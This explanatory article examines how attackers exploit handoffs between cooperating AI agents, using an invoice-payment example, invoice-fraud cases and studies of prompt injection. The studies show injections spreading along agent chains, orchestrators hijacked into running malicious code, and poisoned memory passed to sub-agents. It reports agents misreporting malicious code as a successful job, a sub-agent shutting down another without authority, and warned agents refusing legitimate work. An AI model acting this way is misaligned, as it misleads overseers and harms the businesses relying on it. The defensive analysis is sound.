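# How attackers can exploit handoffs between cooperating AI agents

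## What is a handoff between AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like send an email, query a database or make a payment, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. The model takes these actions through the software around it, not directly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes the usual loop: the software shows the model a list of tools, the model writes a structured request to use one, and the software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before its next step.

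Companies now connect several such agents, each with a narrower job. In a handoff, one agent passes a message, result or task to another, which acts on it. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and collects their results.

Handoffs matter for security because the second agent usually works from what the first one wrote, without seeing what the first one read. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) points out that a single agent can check its own work before acting on it, but that check is lost when one agent fills in the details of an action and another carries it out. If the first agent picks the wrong customer number out of a conversation, the second looks up the wrong customer's accounts and carries on. The paper relies on threat modelling (listing ways a design could fail), so it explains how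 an error could spread from one agent to the next but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### An invoice for $18,400

Suppose a manufacturer has ordered 23 pumps at $800 each from a longtime supplier. The pumps arrive, and the supplier emails an invoice for $18,400, which three agents handle.

The email agent reads the accounts inbox, recognises the attachment as an invoice, and copies out the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the bank account for payment. In the first handoff, it sends these details to the procurement agent, which finds the purchase order for 23 pumps and the warehouse's delivery record. In the second handoff, the procurement agent tells the payment agent that the invoice matches and is due. The payment agent, which has access to the company's bank account, sends $18,400 to the account number in the message.

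Everybody in this version is honest and the supplier gets paid. Even so, each agent relies on things that it has not looked at.

| Agent | What it can see | What it can do | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email agent | The inbox and its attachments | Copy out invoice details; message the procurement agent | That the supplier sent the email, and that the invoice is correct |
| Procurement agent | The email agent's message; purchase orders; delivery records | Match an invoice to an order; ask for payment | That the email agent copied the invoice correctly, and that the bank account is the supplier's |
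| Payment agent | The procurement agent's message; the company's bank account | Send money | That somebody has checked the order, the amount and the account |

The purchase order in this example lists goods, quantities and prices, but no bank account number. The procurement agent's match therefore covers the $18,400 but not the account it will be paid into. The message to the payment agent includes both the amount and the account number under the single word "matches", so the payment agent cannot tell which of them was checked. The handoff passes on the claim without its verification status (whether anybody has checked it). A false account number would get through in the same way, and fraudsters were putting false account numbers on invoices long before AI agents existed.

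The company could put an orchestrator in charge instead. When a clerk asks it to pay the week's invoices, the orchestrator asks the email agent to read them, gets the details back, passes those to the procurement agent for matching, and so on. This raises the number of handoffs from two to six, and every agent still works from another agent's summary. Surapani and colleagues rank the parties in such a system in five layers: the human user, the company that runs the system, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the tools. In their scheme, the orchestrator isn't automatically trusted because it ranks third, so something else still has to judge each action it proposes.

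### Instructions and data in one stream

The fix would be for the agents to treat the invoice as information and take orders only from the company. Ordinary software routinely makes this kind of distinction, but language models have great trouble with it because of how text reaches them.

A model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, tool results and the model's own earlier reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that developers divide this sequence with role tags, which mark one stretch as the user's words and another as a tool's output. The model should treat text tagged as tool output as information and never as instructions. But it learns this rule as a habit during training, and nothing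 outside the model enforces it.

Prompt injection is text that exploits the gap by making a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name when developers were building applications by adding their own instructions to whatever a user typed. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in content that someone else asks the model to process, so the attacker needs no access to the system. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, where a job applicant hides a line in a CV addressed to the model that a recruiter uses to score applications. In the invoice chain, indirect injection would come in through the email agent, the only one of the three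 that reads mail from strangers.

The confusion of data with commands is much older than language models. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) groups prompt injection with the buffer overflow, in which overlong data ends up running as commands, and SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database entry. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the values to the database separately, so that the database cannot run a value as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 had added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

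David C goes further and calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A database handles commands and values differently, so a fix can enforce that difference, whereas a model only predicts the next token. The disagreement is less about the source of the problem than about whether engineers should wait for a fix, and so far David C has the stronger argument. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still treats separating instructions from data as a research problem, and rates role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard boundary.

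Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. Text in the style of a user's request registered as the user's even when its tag marked it as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved their goal) rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The model does represent roles internally, but it assigns them largely by how the text sounds. This leaves a company's payment agent vulnerable, since the attacker chooses how the text sounds.

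Even if models never again obeyed a stranger's text, the invoice chain would still be vulnerable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can do damage through tool arguments, the values that an agent fills in when it calls a tool, even if the agent follows no outside instruction. A bank account number is one of those values, and an invoice with the wrong account number contains no instruction to detect.

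### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks into misusing that authority. Norm Hardy, an operating system designer, coined the term in 1988. His paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file named STAT in a system directory. To let it write there, the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records in a file named BILL. A customer entered BILL as the name of the debugging file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to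 write to BILL. It did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes, and none of them works. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use those. It could refuse only the system directory, but some users had legitimate access there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse BILL, but then somebody would have to amend the compiler each time a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct until the operators widened the compiler's permissions.

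Hardy traces the problem to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters". It had the customer's authority for one job and the operators' authority for another, but no way to keep them separate. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this kind of permission ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where whether a door opens depends on who walks up to it. When the compiler asked for a file by name, the system applied every permission the compiler held to the request.

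The alternative is a capability, a single object that both identifies a resource and grants a particular use of it. A program cannot make up a capability the way it can make up a file name; it has to receive one from someone who already has it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) illustrates this with a word processor. On an ordinary computer, the program gets the name of the document its user clicked on, but it can also open any other file the user owns. With capabilities, it would get access only to the open document, so the worst it could do is ruin that document. In Hardy's case, the operators would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would give it one for the output file. A customer with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to give. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that holds several capabilities and tries each one until something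 works can become a confused deputy again.

The payment agent is much like that compiler. Its authority over the bank account comes from the company, but the payee and the amount come from a message based on a document that an outsider wrote and two other agents passed along. When the agent makes the payment, the bank checks its credentials and finds them valid. Surapani and colleagues argue that this establishes very little, because what matters is whether the right person authorised this particular action, within the scope of what that person delegated. Signatures and tokens can show which agent sent a message without showing whether the action was authorised. In their account, prompt injection is a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on untrusted content from the bottom layer with the authority of the human at the top.

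With capabilities, the payment agent would have no general access to the bank account. For each approved order, it would receive permission to make one payment, in this case $18,400, to the account in the supplier's existing record. A different account number in the message would have no effect. This protection depends heavily on who issues the permission. If another agent issues it after reading the invoice, an attacker could use the invoice to confuse that agent instead.

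Language models differ from the 1988 compiler, which confused its authorities in one specific way that a better design could rule out. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and expects some risk to remain whatever the designers do, so it is sensible to limit what a confused model can reach. One rule David C recommends, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that while a model processes information from a party, it should have only that party's privileges.

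The invoice chain only appears to follow this rule. The email agent, which reads strangers' mail, cannot pay anyone, but the payment agent can, and it reads text derived from that mail. Dividing the work among three agents separates their privileges only if the restriction follows the content through each handoff. That requires provenance, a record of where each claim came from and which agents handled it.

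### MCP, A2A and AP2

Three open protocols cover different parts of such a chain. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links agents to tools. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* defines it as an open standard for how language models communicate with external systems. The procurement agent could use MCP to reach the purchase-order database, whose owner would run an MCP server. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, such a server can offer functions for the model to call, data for it to read and reusable prompt templates. The latest version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. That day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the protocol's developer kits at over 400 million a month.

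A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that links agents to other agents. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. An agent publishes a card with its name, skills, address and authentication method. Another agent sends it a message, which may open a task, and the first agent returns the finished product as an "artifact". Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, stresses that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. The caller sees the card, a task number and the task's states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. An orchestrator that gave the matching job to the procurement agent over A2A would learn that the task was "completed" and receive the result, but it would not see which records the agent had compared unless the agent included them.

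The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records an agent's authority to pay. In the invoice chain, it applies at the last step, where the payment agent is about to send $18,400 based on a message.

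## What does invoice fraud show about handoffs?

People who pay invoices also work from messages. In a sizeable company, the purchasing department places an order, the warehouse receives the goods, an accounts payable clerk processes the invoice and the finance team releases the money. Each knows one part of the transaction and relies on colleagues for the rest. Criminals have exploited this arrangement for years. Their victims report losses to the police and sometimes sue, so there are good public records of how these frauds work.

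Most of these crimes count as business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses by email as someone the company already deals with, such as a supplier or its own chief executive, to get a payment or redirect one. The Justice Department's *Foreign national sentenced to prison for million-dollar business email scheme* (2024) describes a typical case. In October 2020, a group of fraudsters gained access to emails between two companies and learned that one had just billed the other more than a million dollars for completed work. One of the fraudsters registered a web domain that differed from the supplier's by one letter, wrote to the customer as the supplier's president, and claimed that the company had changed bank accounts. The customer wired the money. In 2023, a small business in Indiana lost more than $182,000 to the same false claim about a new bank, according to the Justice Department.

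In the million-dollar case, the work, the invoices and the amount were genuine, so a manager who checked them would have found nothing wrong. Whoever sent the wire had a valid invoice and an account number, and could easily assume that somebody had checked both. If nobody is responsible for checking the account number, a company can pay a thief even when every department does its job properly.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, up from $2.77 billion the year before (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). That is about $123,000 per complaint, and only investment fraud cost victims more in total. Complainants mentioned AI in 135 of these cases, which accounted for $30 million in losses. AI was probably involved in more cases, since the victim of a well-written email can't easily tell whether AI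 wrote it.

### Studco's four payments

*Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (Niemeyer and Wynn, 2025), a federal appeals court decision, describes one of these frauds in unusual detail. Studco, a metal fabricator in New York state, had bought steel from Olympic Steel for more than nine years. In October 2018 it received an email, apparently from an account manager at Olympic, saying that Olympic had changed banks. A Studco employee asked for the new details and got them. Studco sent its next four payments, $558,868.71 in all, to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. The scammers took the money, and Studco had to pay Olympic again.

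The emails contained plenty of clues to the fraud, but nobody at Studco checked with Olympic. The sender's address ended in ".net", whereas Olympic used ".com". The emails gave telephone numbers in two states, and some sentences ended in commas. It was also odd that a steel company in Ohio would bank with a local credit union in Virginia.

The credit union also had a chance to catch the fraud. Studco's payment orders gave the name "Olympic Steel Inc" and an account number, which belonged to a longtime customer of the credit union whom the scammers had tricked with a fake job. The credit union's software compared the names and recorded a warning for each of the four deposits. But it produced hundreds or thousands of such warnings a day, some over a missing initial, and nobody read them. As in the pump example, each message contained a true item, the name, and a false one, the account number.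 The software used only the account number to deposit the money.

A trial judge ordered the credit union to repay Studco. The appeals court reversed that in March 2025, because US commercial law lets a receiving bank rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people. Wynn, unlike Niemeyer, thought an employee might have learned of the mismatch before the last two deposits, since the credit union was already investigating the account, but both agreed that Studco could not recover the money from 1st Advantage. The law generally puts the loss on whoever dealt with the impostor and supplied the wrong number. A company whose AI agent supplies the wrong number should probably expect to bear the loss too, and shouldn't count on the receiving bank to notice the error.

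### A forged approval

Studco's scammers wrote to one company, but in August 2026 somebody sent more than a million emails in three days. Microsoft, which described the campaign that September, said the emails targeted accounts payable departments, mostly in the United States. In each one, the company's chief executive or another senior officer appeared to approve a payment of nearly $50,000 by ACH, the electronic network that US banks use for routine transfers. Below the approval was an invoice for a year's subscription to ServiceNow, a business software company, followed by an exchange in which executives of the two companies discussed the purchase. The approval, invoice and exchange were all fake, and Microsoft found no evidence that anybody had broken into the companies whose names the attackers used.

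Kyle Eaton, of the email security company Sublime, examined an email that used the same imitation ServiceNow address, so it probably belongs to the same campaign. In its forged four-message thread, ServiceNow announced an invoice, an employee of the target company said it was expected, ServiceNow complained that payment was late, and the employee approved it. Eaton calls this a fabricated approval chain.

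The attackers forged both the invoice and a thread in which the right people had reviewed and approved the purchase, so a clerk who opens such an email seems to have only the last step left to do. An agent could also trust the forged approvals, because they reach it as text, just as real ones would. By October 2026, attackers were also addressing invoice emails to AI agents.

Microsoft and Eaton both found comments in the emails' underlying code that looked like leftovers from an AI model. Eaton was fairly certain that AI had written the thread, while Microsoft was more cautious about how much of the campaign AI had produced. The million emails show how easily attackers can now send personalised forgeries, but they are little evidence of how often the forgeries work, because Microsoft gives no figure for the money lost or the number of companies that paid.

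### What accountants do about it

Accounting has developed several controls against false payments, and four of them matter here.

In three-way matching, someone compares the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the invoice before the company pays. This catches wrong prices and quantities, as well as bills for goods that nobody ordered or that never arrived. It would probably have stopped the ServiceNow invoice at any company that hadn't ordered the subscription. It would not have helped Studco, because Studco did owe Olympic money.

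The second control is a protected file of suppliers' bank details that only a few people can edit. The company pays the account in the file and ignores the number on the invoice. A false number on an invoice then has no effect, but fraudsters have a reason to target the file itself. Studco's scammers asked for a change to the supplier's standing details, so they didn't need to alter an invoice. Studco granted that one request and misdirected four payments as a result.

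A call-back protects against fraudulent changes to a supplier's bank details. Before anyone makes the change, an employee telephones the supplier on a number that the company had before the request arrived. If somebody at Studco had instead called a number given in the emails, the scammers might have answered. Hardy, Phillips and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Holland & Knight, write in *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* that a telephone call to the supposed sender will usually defeat this kind of fraud. That is their professional judgement and they give no success rate, but it's hard to see how the Studco scam could have survived a call to Olympic's usual number.

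In April 2025, a bank stopped a fraud against a city government in Oregon by asking another bank a similar question. The city had wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account, which the FBI had flagged the month before in another case, so the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions. The instructions were false, and the sending bank recalled the money.

The fourth control, separation of duties, means that no single party may create a payee, approve an invoice and release the money. It stops a dishonest employee from inventing a supplier and paying it, and it gives a second person the chance to catch what the first one missed. It also creates handoffs, and if the second person only confirms that the first has signed, the invoice has been checked only once.

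| Control | Gap it closes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way matching | Nobody has compared the bill with what the company ordered and received | A correct bill with the wrong bank account |
| Protected supplier file | The sender of an invoice can choose where the money goes | A false change to the file |
| Call-back on a known number | Nobody outside the email has confirmed the change | A fraudster who controls the supplier's telephone, or a clerk who skips the call |
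| Separation of duties | One person can create a payee and pay it | A false claim that everybody passes along |

### The $18,400 invoice again

Suppose that a week before the supplier bills the manufacturer for its 23 pumps, a fake email in the supplier's name announces a new bank account. The invoice that follows is genuine and still shows the old account.

With human staff, an accounts payable clerk reads the announcement and updates the supplier's record. When the invoice arrives with the old account number, the clerk remembers the email and assumes the supplier hasn't updated its template yet. The purchasing department finds that the order, delivery and invoice match. The finance team sees an approved invoice and a supplier record with an account number in it, and sends $18,400 to the fraudster. Weeks later, the real supplier asks why nobody has paid. If the company can't recover the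 money, it pays for the pumps twice, spending $36,800 in total.

This company had three-way matching and separation of duties, and none of the three departments that handled the payment was dishonest. The clerk made the mistake when changing the record, and everyone after that relied on it. A call to the supplier's old number would have stopped the fraud before the invoice arrived.

When the three agents receive the same two emails, the email agent finds one account number on the invoice and another in the announcement, presented as its replacement. It has to send the procurement agent one number, so it sends the newer one. The procurement agent reports a match, as before, and the payment agent sends $18,400 to the fraudster.

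This attack also contains no hidden command for a filter to find. The email agent drew a reasonable conclusion from a false business letter, and its message contains only that conclusion. The sender's address, any strange telephone numbers and the conflict between the two accounts stay in the inbox, which the other two agents cannot read. Someone on a human finance team might not look at the original email either, but they could ask to see it, which the payment agent in this chain cannot do.

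A payment agent that could use only the account details in the supplier file would have sent the money to the right account, if none of the agents could edit the file.

### How far the comparison holds

Separation of duties relies on two people being unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each of two reviewers misses one false request in ten. Both will miss about one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if they always miss the same ones. Human colleagues fall somewhere in between, since they often have the same training and the same boss. Two agents that run on the same model may be closer to always missing the same requests, because an email that persuades one could well persuade the other.

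Using a different model for each agent might help, but the information each agent has access to matters more. If the email agent passes on only a false account number, even a much better model has nothing to compare it with. A second agent that looks up the supplier's record can catch the error even if it runs on the same model as the first. The same is true of people. A single call from Studco to Olympic would have been a better check than having ten employees read the false email.

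Agents also act quickly, and one that pays as soon as an invoice matches leaves less time for anyone to reconsider. Studco's misdirected payments reached the credit union over about six weeks, and a call at any time before the last payment would have saved some of the money. Recovering money depends heavily on discovering the fraud early, but faster payment doesn't lead to earlier discovery. In 2025, the FBI tried to freeze the proceeds of 3,900 frauds of various kinds and stopped 58% of the money. It advises victims to contact their bank immediately. In the pump example, the company finds out when the supplier complains, which may take weeks however quickly the payment went out.

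A bigger difference is that a company can easily give one agent jobs that it would never give to one employee. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an AI able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments can put all of a company's financial controls under a single identity. Bacudo (2026), in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, describes a suite of agents that can already take on new vendors, match invoices to purchase orders and make payments. The agents have separate roles and ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits, so the suite doesn't necessarily break the rule. But if the same login can perform all three jobs, the separate roles give no protection. A limit on payment size might not help either, since $18,400 for pumps that the company really ordered is an ordinary payment.

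Software has one large advantage over people, which is that it can enforce a check every time. A payment program can refuse every changed account until somebody records a confirmation, even at five o'clock on a Friday or when the request seems to come from the chief executive. A clerk who has made forty call-backs this month, all to honest suppliers, will be tempted to skip the next one. *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey of 750 US finance workers by Yooz, a company that sells invoice-processing software. 49% admitted that they had approved, or almost approved, an unusual payment without extra checks because it seemed to come from a trusted source.

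The same survey offers weak evidence that automation helps. Teams that worked mostly by hand lost money in 42% of the fraud attempts they knew about, compared with 30% for highly automated teams and 22% for teams that mixed manual and automated work. Yooz has an interest in the result, and the comparison is flawed because teams that fail to notice unsuccessful attempts know mainly about the ones that cost them money, which makes their loss rate look worse. The survey also didn't test chains of AI agents. Still, the highly automated teams did worse than the mixed ones, so the survey doesn't support taking people out of the process altogether.

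The Studco case shows how a company can waste software's ability to check every payment. The credit union's program compared the names each time, but it couldn't stop a payment, and it gave so many warnings about trivial differences that reading them all was impractical. Blocking every payment with a missing initial would have held up too many payments, so somebody has to decide which mismatches should stop one. A changed bank account is an easy one to include, because suppliers rarely change banks and a phone call can settle the matter.

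## How does an injected instruction spread between agents?

The agents in the pump example repeated a false claim, but none of them followed an attacker's instructions. Prompt injection gives an attacker more control, but at first only over the agent that reads the injected text, which is rarely the one the attacker wants to control. An instruction hidden in an invoice has to pass through two handoffs to get from the email agent to the payment agent.

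*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 routes for attacking multi-agent systems, including three broad ones. An agent can copy the injected instruction into its own message, so the next agent reads it too. It can pass on a report that leads the orchestrator to call a more powerful agent. Or it can create a sub-agent that starts with its parent's memory or permissions, including anything an attacker has put there.

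### Copying the instruction onward

An ordinary injected instruction tends to stop at the first agent. An email agent might obey it, for example, but would send only the result to a procurement agent. A self-copying instruction also gets the email agent to repeat the instruction in its output, so the procurement agent receives it too. The procurement agent's legitimate tasks regularly arrive as text from the same sender, so it has little basis for obeying those and ignoring the injected instruction.

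*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested how an injected instruction spreads along chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and the agents after it had jobs such as summariser, editor and writer. Lee and Tiwari wrote 120 user requests and paired them with documents containing malicious text. For comparison, they also tried an instruction that did not copy itself and only made the first agent give the second a single order.

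When every agent could see the full message history, the self-copying version succeeded more often than the single order at spreading scams, malware links and manipulated content, by about 14% with GPT-4o and about threefold with GPT-3.5. But the single order did about 8% better at stealing data in the longer chains, probably because several agents had to cooperate on the theft and copying gave each of them one more step to get right.

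The self-copying version succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only part of the history. One agent that failed to copy the instruction could then stop it from spreading, whereas with the full history later agents could still read the original. The single order rarely spread beyond the second agent.

GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at spotting attacks but was still the more dangerous of the two, because a more capable model passes on an injected instruction more reliably once it has been fooled. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored it. GPT-3.5 seldom ignored an attack, but it often garbled the copy or did nothing at all.

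Lee and Tiwari also built a simulated town where 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. Each agent could recall three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model rated them. The model rated the infected text about 2 out of 10, so agents soon stopped recalling it and the infection died out. When the researchers changed the text so that it also manipulated the rating, it scored 10 and reached all 50 agents in about eleven turns.

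As a defence, the researchers put the sending agent's name at the start of each message. This alone cut the attack success rate by only 5%. Combined with a symbol marking which text came from agents, it stopped all of their handwritten attacks. The symbol alone let 76% of attacks through once the researchers had adapted the attack to it. The sender's name identifies only the last agent to handle the text, so it doesn't show who originally wrote it.

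In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied worm-like spread among seven agents in a simulated laboratory. One agent managed the project and another operated the laboratory robot. Once normal work had started, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other five. They counted the attack as successful if an agent then ordered the robot to do something that would wreck the laboratory. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, and ran each combination of model and defence 36 times.

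Without a defence, the attack on the laboratory worked in 23.3% of runs. With GPT-4o mini it worked half the time. The agents mostly reworded the instruction as they would any other request to a colleague, so a filter that looked for the original wording would have missed many of the later versions.

The best defence gave every agent a false memory of refusing a malicious message and warning the others, and it raised survival to 90%. Written safety instructions did almost as well, at 87% to 88%, but made the agents much less cooperative. In a separate test with strange but harmless requests, agents accepted 87% without a defence, about as many with the false memories, and only 52% or 61% with safety instructions, depending on the wording. A company that looked only at the survival figures could easily choose a defence that makes its agents refuse legitimate work.

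OpenAI has long since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) tested newer models. The researchers put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them standing instructions to spread an ideology. They counted an agent as infected if it was advocating the ideology in its own memory file by the end. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible to a belief in AI supremacy, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Another ideology they tested, a love of whales, spread more widely.

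In those experiments, a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them. That's encouraging, although the laboratory study gives reason to check what else a warning makes agents refuse. The experiments also differ from an attack on a payment system. The researchers controlled an entire agent, while an outside attacker may only be able to send an email, and they tested whether agents would take up a cause, not whether they would send money.

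### Redirecting the orchestrator

An orchestrator needs progress reports from its agents so that it can try something else if, for example, one of them can't open a file. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, separate the content that agents produce from what they call metadata, meaning the status reports, error messages and progress updates that determine which agent acts next.

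Control-flow hijacking uses a web page or file whose text looks like metadata. The agent that reads it includes the text in its report to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then receives what looks like an ordinary problem with the task, and a way to solve it, from the agent it had just assigned the job. Because an orchestrator's role is to find agents that can solve problems, it calls one that can run code.

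The reading agent can pass on the injected instruction without obeying it, just by reporting what it found. The orchestrator then receives the attacker's words as a report from a cooperating agent. Triedman and colleagues call the reading agent a confused deputy. Hardy's term arguably fits the orchestrator better, since the orchestrator has the authority to call the code-running agent and the attacker doesn't.

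The researchers tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page, and the attack succeeded if the system tried to run code that would give an outsider control of the computer. The researchers ran each combination of framework, model and wording ten times. They also tried three older prompt injection templates and directly asking the system to do the harmful thing.

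| Framework and arrangement | Control-flow hijacking, lowest to highest model | Older injection templates | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 33–88% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 38–98% | Not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, agents in a fixed order | 60–100% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 43–62% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 2–90% | 0% | 50% |

Triedman and colleagues report success rates of 45% to 64%, averaged over models. At least one of these averages must be wrong, because they give 58% for the AutoGen agents that run in a fixed order, but every model tested in that setup scored at least 60%. The error understates the attack's success rate.

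They argue that control-flow hijacking is a different threat from ordinary prompt injection, which targets a single agent's reasoning. Their best evidence comes from GPT-4o systems, which never ran the malicious code when a user directly asked them to, and refused outright 72% of the time. The same systems ran it in 58% to 90% of trials after reading the hostile page, a vulnerability that a safety test of GPT-4o alone would have missed.

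The comparison with older injections is less convincing. The researchers designed their own pages for multi-agent systems but took the other templates from earlier work, so those templates may have scored near zero only because they suited the task badly. The attack also fits the usual definition of indirect prompt injection, so it's probably best described as prompt injection aimed at the handoff.

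Some individual runs are more worrying than the averages. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings into it, but told the orchestrator that the job had gone well, and the orchestrator then had the code run. In an AutoGen run, one agent refused to write malicious code, so another agent wrote some with a comment saying not to execute it, and a third agent executed it anyway.

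The attack worked even on AutoGen agents that took turns in a fixed order, with no orchestrator choosing which went next, because they could all read some of the shared history and one of them could run code. A fixed order is therefore a poor defence unless the system also limits what each agent may do on its turn.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are also out of date, and the exact rates probably don't hold for current models. The design stayed in use longer. The security company Trail of Bits reproduced the attack on Google's Agent Development Kit in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, using an orchestrator, an agent that browsed the web and an agent that ran code. The company released demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the attack is possible on another framework but not how often it works.

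In one demonstration, a web page leaves a false user preference in the browsing agent's memory, which changes how the agent later treats an unrelated page. Another exploits a loop in which the code-running agent can create web pages and the browsing agent can read them, so each can give the other new instructions. A third system uses a model to screen web content as a security check, but the attack enters through something other than the page's content, so the check doesn't screen it.

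Trail of Bits concludes that designers should treat every agent as possibly compromised, and that an agent with high privileges shouldn't accept output from one with low privileges without validation. The software that connects the agents should do the validation, because a manipulated agent can give a false answer about whether something is safe. The company also suggests asking whether the job needs several agents, and matching pumps to a purchase order may well not need them.

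### What a sub-agent inherits

Many agents can create temporary sub-agents. An agent with a long task might start one to search the web and another to write a summary. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) assumes that an attacker has already compromised one agent and examines what happens to the sub-agents that agent creates.

The sub-agent in this case starts work with the injected instruction already in its memory, next to its real instructions and the parent's earlier conversations. Because the instruction doesn't arrive as a new message, nothing would naturally prompt the sub-agent to check where it came from.

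Cai and colleagues model such a system as a family tree, with a main agent at the root and one parent for every other agent. In this model, a child should get only the memory its task requires, which may be all of its parent's memory, a selected part or none. It should be able to use only the tools its role requires, and only its parent or the main agent should be able to shut it down.

In the worst case, a framework copies a parent agent's entire memory to every sub-agent it creates. An instruction injected into the main agent's memory then reaches its sub-agents, their sub-agents and every agent below them. A sub-agent that starts from a short, fixed description of its job gets the instruction only if somebody included it in that description.

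They then tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, mostly with its default settings but with command-line access switched on. They found four flaws:

- **Memory.** The researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history, and said nothing to the sub-agent about the file. When a message to the sub-agent contained the word, it read out the file.
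- **Tools.** OpenClaw gave sub-agents nearly every tool by default, whatever their job. One of them ran a disguised malicious program and set it to start again at the next login, and the framework raised no objection.
- **Out-of-date information.** The main agent checked a shared file, found that it said "SAFE" and recorded it as verified. Another agent changed the file to "COMPROMISED", but the record still said that it was safe.
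- **Shutdown.** A sub-agent that reported the price of bitcoin agreed to shut down another that was tracking the price, although it had no authority over it.

The third flaw makes an attack hard to clean up. If the company deletes an injected instruction from the main agent's memory, existing sub-agents keep their copies and can go on following them. The fourth flaw would allow a compromised agent to shut down another agent whose job was to check its work.

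All four attacks also worked with five other models, from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI (GPT-5.2-Codex). Cai and colleagues conclude that the framework is at fault and that changing the model gives no meaningful protection. They are right about the copying and the excess tools, which exist whatever model the agent runs. But whether a sub-agent acts on the instructions it inherits depends partly on the model. Cai and colleagues show that each attack can work but give no success rates, so a more resistant model might follow inherited instructions less often.

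Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, did better. Their sub-agents start from a role description and don't get the parent's whole memory, and neither framework has long-lived sub-agents like the one that shut down its neighbour in OpenClaw. Hermes also asks the user to confirm some dangerous commands. But neither framework enforces a list of tools for each role, and Cai and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to missing features, so it could disappear as the developers add them.

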